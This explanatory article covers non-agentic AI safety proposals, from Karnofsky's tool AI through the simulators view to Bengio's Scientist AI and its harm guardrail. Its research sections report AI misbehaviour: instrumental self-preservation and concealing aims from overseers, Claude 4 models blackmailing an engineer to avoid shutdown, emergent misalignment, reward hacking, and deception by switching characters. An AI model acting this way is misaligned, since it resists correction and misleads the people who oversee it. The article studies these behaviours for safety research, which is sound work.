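# Non-Agentic AI as a Safety Strategy: From Tool AI to Scientist AI

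## What makes an AI an agent, and can a planner be kept as a tool?

Non-agentic AI is AI designed to have no goals about the state of the world, however capable it is. Some AI safety researchers propose building such systems instead of AI agents, or alongside them as a check. An agent selects its outputs to bring about outcomes in the world that it is disposed to favour. A non-agentic system would answer questions, make predictions or give explanations, and people would decide what to do with its output.

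In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued for "tool AI", software that works out and displays options and leaves the action to a person. Around 2022 some writers described language models as simulators, which continue a text and produce characters in it without sharing the characters' aims. The most developed proposal for non-agentic AI is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that explains its data and estimates how probable statements are.

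All of this responds to the danger that a capable AI with goals tends to acquire instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so a plan that keeps it running scores better than the same plan without that precaution. The same is true if the goal is to win at chess or sell shoes. Bengio and colleagues list staying in operation, control over the environment, knowledge of it, and self-improvement as instrumental goals. The environment includes people, who may want to switch the AI off, so the AI does better by hiding its aims while it is weaker than they are. None of this requires malice or a careless developer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts power-seeking among the risks that can arise whatever the developers intended. Non-agentic AI is attractive because an AI without goals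 would have no reason to keep itself running.

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolding all bear on where an AI's goals might come from. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. A training program gives the model the start of a passage, mostly written by people, compares its prediction of the next words with the real ones, and adjusts the model to shrink the error. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a scoring procedure rewards some of the model's outputs and the rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and may carry out what it suggests. It can turn a pure question-answerer into an agent by prompting it for the next step towards some goal, carrying out the answer, feeding back the result and repeating. Bengio and colleagues concede that their own system could be turned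 into an agent this way by bad actors.

### Karnofsky's proposal

In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The institute wanted to make a future superhuman AI "Friendly" by designing its utility function, a rule that scores every outcome so that the AI can pursue the one with the highest score. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from launching such an AI above 90 per cent, even if a hundred expert reviewers had checked the safety argument before launch. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI.

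His example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program gains nothing when the user accepts a route, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score well on P. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can write the summary step and leave out the execution.

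Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from oracle AI, which is confined to answering questions. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either a hostile agent trapped in a box or an agent with a utility function so well designed that it would "wish" to answer helpfully. He thought the second kind would be about as hard to build as a Friendly agent. A tool has no motive that would need containing. It can still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception from it.

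He also argued that tools "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI will work. He said that practically all software so far could run as a tool, and he thought, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence by its nature involves considering and scoring actions before executing any. He complained that the institute's literature assumed the opposite without argument. The passage, which a reader reposted in full as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, criticizes a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro that people often cited to show that AIs would acquire certain goals. Omohundro's definition of artificial intelligence already included having goals and acting on them.

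He answered two objections in advance. The first was that a tool might need to act in order to gather data. He wrote that a tool treats its data, D, as fixed, and if more data would help, it can display that as a suggestion. The second was that a tool might need to rewrite its own code. He replied that it could do so for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a new tool.

### The objections of 2012

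The institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the word "display" hid most of the difficulty. Karnofsky had earlier described his tool as a program that builds a utility function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the best one. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky wrote that this left four things unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, models the world, searches for plans, and explains the plan it chooses.

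He pointed out that no program can search through all possible actions. A computer can check any given solution to a Rubik's Cube exactly, yet it took researchers about thirty years to prove that some positions need 20 moves and then to find a method that never needs more. A general planner would return a decent answer, and the kind of answer would depend on its search method as well as on P. Explaining the plan is an even harder problem. The true explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If the designers require plans that people can understand, the program has to choose among explanations by their predicted effect on the reader, and the designers have to specify which effects count as good.

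Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how that goes wrong. A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will inevitably die of it soon. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The program scores well on accuracy because its prediction came true. Scoring it on how good the result is would favour useful falsehoods, and scoring it on the man's happiness would favour persuading him to take drugs.

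Stuart Armstrong, who was working on oracle AI, argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a plan's summary can leave out the drawback people care about most. A superintelligent planner's best plan will not include a step that reads "kill everyone". It will list ordinary steps, such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician and typing commands, so people can judge it only by the summary. If the designers' definition of a good summary overlooks human autonomy, for example, the summary won't mention that a plan destroys it. Yudkowsky gave a more everyday example in the comments under his own post. Two plans would each get a grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. The program would list that effect only if it had some model of what she values. It could not list every effect, because the list would never end.

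Armstrong went further and argued that a tool would tend to produce seductive plans. A plan that told people to kill one named person after another would score badly, because they would soon stop following it. The highest-scoring plans would be ones that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. This argument depends on an assumption about what P measures, which readers identified in the comments under *Tools versus agents*. If P measures what would happen if someone carried out the plan, and the program merely reports the scores, then nothing rewards a seductive presentation. If P measures what will happen once the program has shown the plan, the reader's reaction affects the score, and manipulation can raise it. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than a free agent, and that it was more sensible to study oracles.

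Karnofsky replied with a concrete design in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He started from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. The printing and answering would follow fixed procedures that used no utility function, and no code would carry out the policy. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the output looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

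Yudkowsky answered that AIXI cannot represent the purpose. It predicts its sensory input by weighing a vast number of candidate programs, and it can maximise only some function of that input. No one can read the programs' inner workings as statements about the world. Karnofsky did not think such problems trivial, but said that ordinary developers solve them all the time. He would learn nothing from a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but he can see from its interface what it predicts and why. He asked for examples of existing software where building and inspecting had failed and proving safety in advance had been necessary. Other commenters offered cryptography and the Space Shuttle's navigation code.

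The objectors have the stronger argument about the summary. The Google Maps interface works because its programmers knew beforehand what drivers want to see. A general planner needs a general method of deciding what matters to people, which is close to the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. But his case for feedback still holds. Even if the summary is imperfect, someone who can read a plan and refuse it has a chance to catch errors that an agent would have carried out.

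Yudkowsky disputed the prediction as well. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice only the software that consults them. He argued that human advice is usually not worth the trouble of getting it, and the essayist Gwern Branwen later developed this idea into an argument that agents would outcompete tools.

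### One route planner under four definitions

The comments on Armstrong's post suggest that the difference between displaying a plan and executing it may be the wrong way to separate tools from agents. For example, a company's route planner, the "time planner", predicts the driving time of each route and displays the fastest. The company then retrains the same program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a driver accepts the suggested route. This "acceptance planner" may learn to favour familiar main roads, or to understate the arrival time if it also controls the time shown on the screen. Both versions calculate and then display, so both are tools by the letter of Karnofsky's instructions.

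In economics and much of AI, an agent is an **expected-utility maximiser**. It picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, the sum over outcomes *o* of Pr(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). But any behaviour maximises some U. If U is 1 for whatever the system did and 0 for everything else, the system counts as a perfect maximiser. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and so "has the goal" of 20 degrees. Its other example is a rock, which might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Karnofsky conceded that Google Maps could be described this way, but argued that no such utility function actually drives the program.

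By this definition, the time planner maximises speed and the acceptance planner maximises acceptance, so both are agents with different utility functions. One repair is to count a system as an agent only if its utility function describes its behaviour more briefly than listing the behaviour would. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) finds two faults in this test. A system with only two possible actions can't pass, because its behaviour is already too simple to shorten, and a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly would still count as an agent with the goal of blocking water.

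Kenton and colleagues propose a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the cheese were mostly on the left and the mouse could learn this over repeated trials, it would choose left, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

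Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that made it. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, the existing thermostat would work as before, but the thermostat's designers would have built a different one had they known. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues classify the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen program it produces.

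We can test the route planners by changing how drivers respond to the routes they see. If drivers began to distrust motorways, the time planner would go on showing the same routes, and retraining it on driving times would not make it cater to the distrust. The acceptance planner would show different routes once retrained. The causal definition therefore counts only the acceptance planner as an agent, provided the system being tested includes the training. An acceptance planner that is frozen, and so never retrained, is not an agent under this definition. If the system also includes the company's engineers, the time planner counts as an agent too, because the engineers would surely respond if customers stopped following its advice.

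**Agency relative to a frame.** Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can ascribe agency to a system without first choosing a frame of reference. They consider four usual conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs. Each requires a prior decision, such as whether the learning algorithm is inside the boundary, or whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adapting. The argument is philosophical, and they leave the mathematics of frames to later work. *Discovering Agents* also acknowledges that its result depends on which variables the modeller chooses. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) treats agency as a matter of consistent interpretation and ignores how a system came about. On this account, even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation on which it "acts",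 though only within that interpretation.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way of choosing, the "intentional stance", in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires when that helps to understand it. This adds nothing for the time planner, because "it shows the route with the lowest predicted time" fully describes its behaviour. For the acceptance planner, "it is trying to get drivers to say yes" is the quickest way to anticipate the flattering arrival times. An observer who follows many drivers would therefore notice the change by this test too, but the stance would be of no use to someone who sees a single suggested route. Frame-dependence makes it hard to certify that a system is simply not an agent, but an engineer can still fix a frame, such as the program plus its training, and ask whether anything in it favours one state of the world over another.

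Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on three pillars: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system and its freedom to choose among them. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and have none. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting on that preference. The paper's argument uses no equations, so the three have no common scale, and it would be hard to say which of two quite different systems is more of an agent.

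That hardly matters when comparing two versions of one system. The retrained planner has about the same intelligence, since it uses the same map and the same search. Its affordances are still a route on a screen, or slightly more if it now sets the arrival time. Its goal-directedness has increased, because training has favoured an outcome in the world: what drivers do. The time planner also affects the world, since thousands of drivers who follow its advice will change the traffic, but its training didn't reward it for that effect. Predictions that alter what they predict raise a separate difficulty.

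Karnofsky's rule that a tool should display its results and not execute them limits an AI's affordances, but imperfectly. Bengio and colleagues note that even a system on an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it. The rule does not limit goal-directedness. The acceptance planner got its goal from the reward signal, without the company having to write any code that executes anything.

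## Is a model that only predicts text free of goals?

The acceptance planner learned to please drivers because its training rewarded it for what they did. Pretraining involves nothing like the drivers' responses, because the model's predictions don't change the rest of the passage. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model trained only this way is not an agent, although it can write in the voice of one.

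Janus compared a model that only predicts text to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student taking an exam and a rock rolling downhill, but the wish to pass the exam belongs to the student, not the laws. Janus likewise described a language model as a rule for continuing text, and called the model a simulator and the characters in the text its simulacra. On this view, a character can have goals that the model does not have.

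Suppose a prompt describes a council meeting about closing a bridge to cars, where a cyclist and a baker who relies on passing traffic both plan to speak. A good model will continue with a plea to keep the bridge open to cars if the baker speaks first, and a plea to close it if the cyclist does. Each speech argues for an outcome, but pretraining did not favour either one. Janus wrote that the network "would be just as willing to simulate an agent with opposite goals".

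The scoring rule supports this. The model's penalty for each word is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose Margaret's next word is "traffic" 70 per cent of the time and "customers" otherwise. If the model gives "traffic" probability *p* and "customers" 1 − *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.7. The model therefore does best by matching how often Margaret uses each word, even when she argues badly, whereas an agent trying to win the vote would choose the more persuasive word every time.

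The model also doesn't write its own training passages, so it can't steer towards easy ones during pretraining. Janus contrasted it with an image generator trained to make pictures that a second program can't tell from real ones. One generator of anime characters always hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw and its training scored the pictures it produced.

In the comments under the essay, Oliver Habryka objected that predicting a text can take quite different abilities from writing it. In an example he cited from Yudkowsky, a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the page has to factor. The model's inner workings may therefore not resemble any character. Rohin Shah replied that the essay still gives a good first guess about how a purely pretrained model behaves. To make that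 guess, one works out what process probably produced the text so far and what that process would write next. He agreed that this reveals little about the model's internal mechanism.

Shah's reading is safer. It leaves open whether a model that predicts well has a hidden goal of its own, a question janus also set aside by assuming that training produces a model that only predicts.

### Asking for a careful human researcher

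A rule without goals can still produce a dangerous character, so someone has to choose the characters. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed asking the model for the text that human researchers would write, for instance on AI safety. Their method treats the prompt as evidence about where a text came from. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want). The model continued with a passage explaining that no single solution exists, as most articles with that title would. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, which named a research group as the source, the model wrote an announcement of a full solution. The new title changed the likely author, but it couldn't make the solution real.

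The plan fails when the likely author is an AI. GPT-3.5 ended one essay on the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." In 1990 only exceptional human players could produce an exceptionally strong game of chess, but by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expected the same shift in other fields as AI improves and more of its writing enters the training data. If the likeliest author of a brilliant safety proposal is a deceptive AI, a model that accurately predicts the proposal will produce text designed to deceive its readers.

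Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a thousand that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and one in a million that people will solve the alignment problem within a year. Assume also that the superintelligence, if it exists, would publish a convincing fake solution, since it could do so whenever it liked. If the prompt states that a solution has appeared, the odds are then 0.001 to 0.000001, or a thousand to one, that the hostile AI wrote it. A model that gives this possibility enough weight may imitate a manipulative superintelligence even if none exists, and even a rough imitation could do harm.

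Hubinger and colleagues considered several fixes. A prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, so nobody can build a powerful AI. But no prompt can lower the model's probability of a hostile AI below its estimate that one already exists. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, but they would have to catch every piece, and an AI could still get people to write text that served its goals. Users could split a project into many short pieces of research, each of which humans could plausibly have done. But they couldn't include one result in the next prompt, because a year of research appearing overnight would itself be a sign of AI.

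The paper's last fix was to prompt models only for work that people could plausibly have produced. It still called conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. The limit looks tighter now than in 2023, because an AI may have written even ordinary prose.

Bengio and colleagues also object to the safe case. People, who are agents, wrote the training text, so a model that imitates them well also imitates their drives. If a story is about a man whose colleagues plan to replace him, a convincing continuation will probably have him resist. A scaffold can then give that character a way to act, even if the model was trained only to predict text. If the scaffold sends the emails that Margaret drafts, the councillors receive a real campaign, whether the goal belongs to Margaret or to the model.

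### What happens when developers change the text

Researchers can test the idea that training teaches a model which character it is writing. If it does, training on a few examples of one bad habit should also give the model the other traits of a bad character.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found this effect by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. According to Nature Asia's summary of the work, which *Nature* published in 2026, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, including some that said AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, against 0 per cent for the original model.

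The controls are more informative than the main result. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The code was still insecure, but writing it no longer implied bad intent. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the misbehaviour. It is explained rather well if the model infers what kind of person would give the answers in its training examples, then responds as that person would.

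*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the result to wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that controlled the effect. Strengthening it made the model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

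The character can also depend on the setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless answers. The models looked fine on standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt mentioned coding, and they did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. This is good evidence that models play characters, and it means that testing only one character can miss misbehavior. But all of these experiments changed or measured how a character behaves, so they are not evidence that the model underneath lacks goals.

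By the time a model is fine-tuned, it has already been trained on a great deal of text about AI, much of it about AI going wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether that text affects how a model behaves. They pretrained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and varied only the text about AI. Two of the models received extra synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to the assistant's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

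| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

So ordinary writing about AI worsens how a model represents an AI assistant. The extra stories of misbehaviour had a weaker effect, which disappeared in new scenarios. After further training on conversations and on people's preferences between answers, the model trained on those stories scored better than the ordinary one. The benefit of the good examples lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the good examples did not protect it against emergent misalignment. The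 models were also small, and picking one of two options is much easier than acting over many steps.

This experiment also supports the idea of characters. It doesn't show whether the model has goals of its own. The answers followed what the model had read, as one would expect from a predictor without goals, but a model with goals could learn from its reading too.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies Anthropic's much larger Claude models. In one fictional test, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers think the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in dramatic stories, because their safety training consisted mostly of chat and had not covered situations where the AI acts through software tools. In a related test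 about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This strongly supports the explanation based on characters, and the effect of the name is hard to explain otherwise. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the stories, though adding them to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. It also does not show what, if anything, the model itself favours.

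### Reinforcement learning and the Assistant

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a modern chatbot as a language model that writes one character, the Assistant. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, refines that character. The researchers are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of the system's goals, and they ran a test that bears directly on this question.

In the prompt, a user's message offered the Assistant either a task Claude likes, such as a probability puzzle, or one it dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water, depending on a coin toss. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In one version, heads meant the puzzle, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions that swapped the tasks and the sides of the coin,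 the model still favoured the result the Assistant would prefer. Before post-training, the same model typically stayed near 50 per cent.

This is the best evidence either way on whether the model itself lacks goals. The pretrained model behaved as janus would predict. The post-trained model did not behave like a pure predictor, which would not expect a fair coin to favour puzzles. Marks and colleagues offer a milder explanation, that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. They also found that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. A model with a strong agenda of its own would be unlikely to get sidetracked so easily.

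Still, the premise of the original argument doesn't hold for reinforcement learning, which scores text the model has produced, as the anime generator's training scored its pictures, and often scores what the text achieves. Marks and colleagues point out that networks without pretraining have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning. Any goals those networks have did not come from characters in human writing.

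They give two reasons why a language model might keep relying on characters anyway. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing character is easier than building an agent from scratch. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training, but they did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

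Characters seem to survive some reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Reward hacking led to broad misbehaviour, which ordinary safety training removed in chat but not in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Documents that broke the link between reward hacking and bad character removed the broader misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it.

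Rewards can also shape which character a model writes as. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then reward it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and the model doesn't write as Alice on this topic, but the user is still misled. A developer who checked only whether the characters were honest would miss the deception.

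## How is Scientist AI meant to predict without pursuing goals?

A model that predicts human writing also learns to imitate the writers' aims. Scientist AI would instead predict whether statements are true. Its designers hope this will make it a neutral predictor that doesn't imitate those aims.

The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues has two components. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and weights each one by how well it explains the data and how simple it is. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the answer's probability by taking a weighted average over the theories. Suppose a fishery has collapsed, and the world model gives a weight of 0.7 to overfishing and 0.3 to warmer water. A fishing ban would restore the stock with probability 0.8 if overfishing is to blame, and 0.1 if warmer water is. The inference machine should put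 the probability that a ban would work at 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. It would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones.

Scientist AI's developers expected to train it from scratch in the long term. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing language model to work out how a request might lead to harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replaced much of the informal argument with definitions and a theorem. In the system it describes, an Explainer suggests statements that might help to answer a query, and a Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

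### Turning text into evidence

The Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². A language model trained on that page learns to write similar sentences. The Predictor's training data would instead record that the society made this claim there in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false. The Predictor would treat the claim itself as unknown, and should give it a very low probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

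Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualization. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else, even a greeting such as "Hello!", becomes a record that a particular source said it at a particular time. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would start to repeat the sentence, but a Predictor trained on the rewritten records would mainly learn about the people who write such things.

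Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations. This gives the Predictor practice at judging claims even in subjects where the data contain few established facts. Suppose a new drug has a 10 per cent chance of working before any reports. If its manufacturer would announce that it works with probability 0.95 if it did and 0.9 if it didn't, the announcement would raise the chance only to 10.5 per cent. If an independent trial would report success with probability 0.8 for a working drug and 0.05 for a useless one, a report of success would raise the chance from 10 to 64 per cent.

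These are applications of Bayes' rule. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the result of applying the rule to every statement and all the records at once. The training error reaches zero only if every answer matches the posterior. No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so the Predictor would approximate it, and more computing power should bring it closer. The paper calls such answers honest, even when they are wrong, because they depend on the evidence and the prior probabilities and not on the effects the answers will have.

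The paper gives requirements for rewriting the data but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Developing one would take a lot of work, because it would have to sort an enormous amount of text, and any claim it mistook for a measurement would enter the data as a fact. The paper says such errors will probably be rare and recommends extra caution where they matter.

### Training that ignores consequences

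Rewriting the data deals with imitation, but it would not stop the Predictor from learning to influence people if its training rewarded influence. The paper therefore requires consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on what happens in the world after a prediction is released. The route planner that learned to flatter its drivers would break this rule. So would a company that released ten versions of a Predictor and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, since a version could be selected for making its own forecasts come true.

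The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may also record what happened after a release and include those records in a later training run like any other data, but they may not use them to score the Predictor that made the forecast.

The paper also states the rule as a symmetry. The training objective must give the same score to two Predictors that differ only by a reshuffling of future events, provided the reshuffling leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. The paper's example is a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as that is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a Predictor could steer the counter to +5 by forecasting that a step to the right is more likely when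 the counter is below 5 and a step to the left is more likely when it is above.

But left and right are equally likely in the prior, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must lean in opposite directions at mirror-image positions. If it leans right at −3, it must lean left at +3. It therefore can't steer the counter to +5, which would require leaning right at both positions, but it could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image.

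The paper requires this symmetry of the training process, not of every partly trained Predictor, because a Predictor can make lopsided errors by accident. It acknowledges that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that the exact relation between the symmetry and the plain rule against rewarding consequences needs more work.

### Withholding dangerous answers

A Predictor that answers questions regardless of the consequences would also help a poisoner. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing that number, the surrounding program uses the Predictor to estimate the probability that doing so will cause harm. If that probability is 30 per cent,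 the program returns "no prediction" instead.

The guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event H if the program releases the answer with the probability if it doesn't. It measures the difference in log-odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. If the chance of harm is 2 per cent with the answer and 1 per cent without it, the log-odds rise by −3.892 − (−4.595), or about 0.70. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

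Measuring risk in log-odds makes the guardrail stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. With the same threshold, it would release an answer that raised the risk from 30 to 41 per cent. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.4 would also all pass, but together they could take the risk from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor matched the posterior perfectly, and say that developers must check this assumption for each use. They also assume that silence is safe, which it may not be when a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

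People have to define H. The paper concedes that a definition able to withstand an AI optimising against it would arguably already solve the alignment problem. It says the definition can be less robust here because the Predictor's training rewards don't depend on H.

### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If these are too low in the wrong places, dangerous answers get through. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Its theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

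Pr(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper defines the two quantities by sorting possible Predictors into bands, each containing Predictors with about the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, before any training. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. If R_shell is one in a hundred, a C_bad of 100 is enough to raise the bound to 1.

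The proof is short. A trained Predictor must fall in some band, and the dangerous share of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the overall chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The hard part is showing that this product is small. The paper argues that both C_bad and R_shell are small, but nobody has measured them, and the paper says that neither can be computed directly in practice.

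For R_shell, it argues that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Suppose this harm takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, and one Predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

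The paper calls these numbers illustrative and does not assume independence in the theorem. Assuming independence would be misleading here, because a network that underrates psychological harm in general would make most of the 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had that fault, R_shell would be nearer to one in a thousand than to 10^−20,000. The paper acknowledges that its estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors follow common patterns of error.

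The argument about C_bad is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, and it is an advantage over reinforcement learning on outcomes, where such a signal may exist. But the accident could still be likely, because it would happen if some feature that helps prediction also tended to make a network dangerous.

Researchers could test the claim that R_shell is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, especially since randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, which makes the low-error bands very hard to sample. The paper also offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the argument about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and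 is then as safe as the posterior behind the same guardrail. This result does not rule out a dangerous Predictor partway through training.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous Predictor as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. However, one of those conditions is that the chance is small, and the theorem does not give a number for it.

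The theorem also covers only dangers that come from the Predictor's own hidden aims. The paper excludes:

- people who misuse an honest Predictor;
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor;
- hostile queries, and data or prior probabilities that someone has rigged;
- several Predictors interacting with one another.

Even the definition of danger depends on the posterior. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, a Predictor that helps people make it can count as safe.

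### Predictions that change the world

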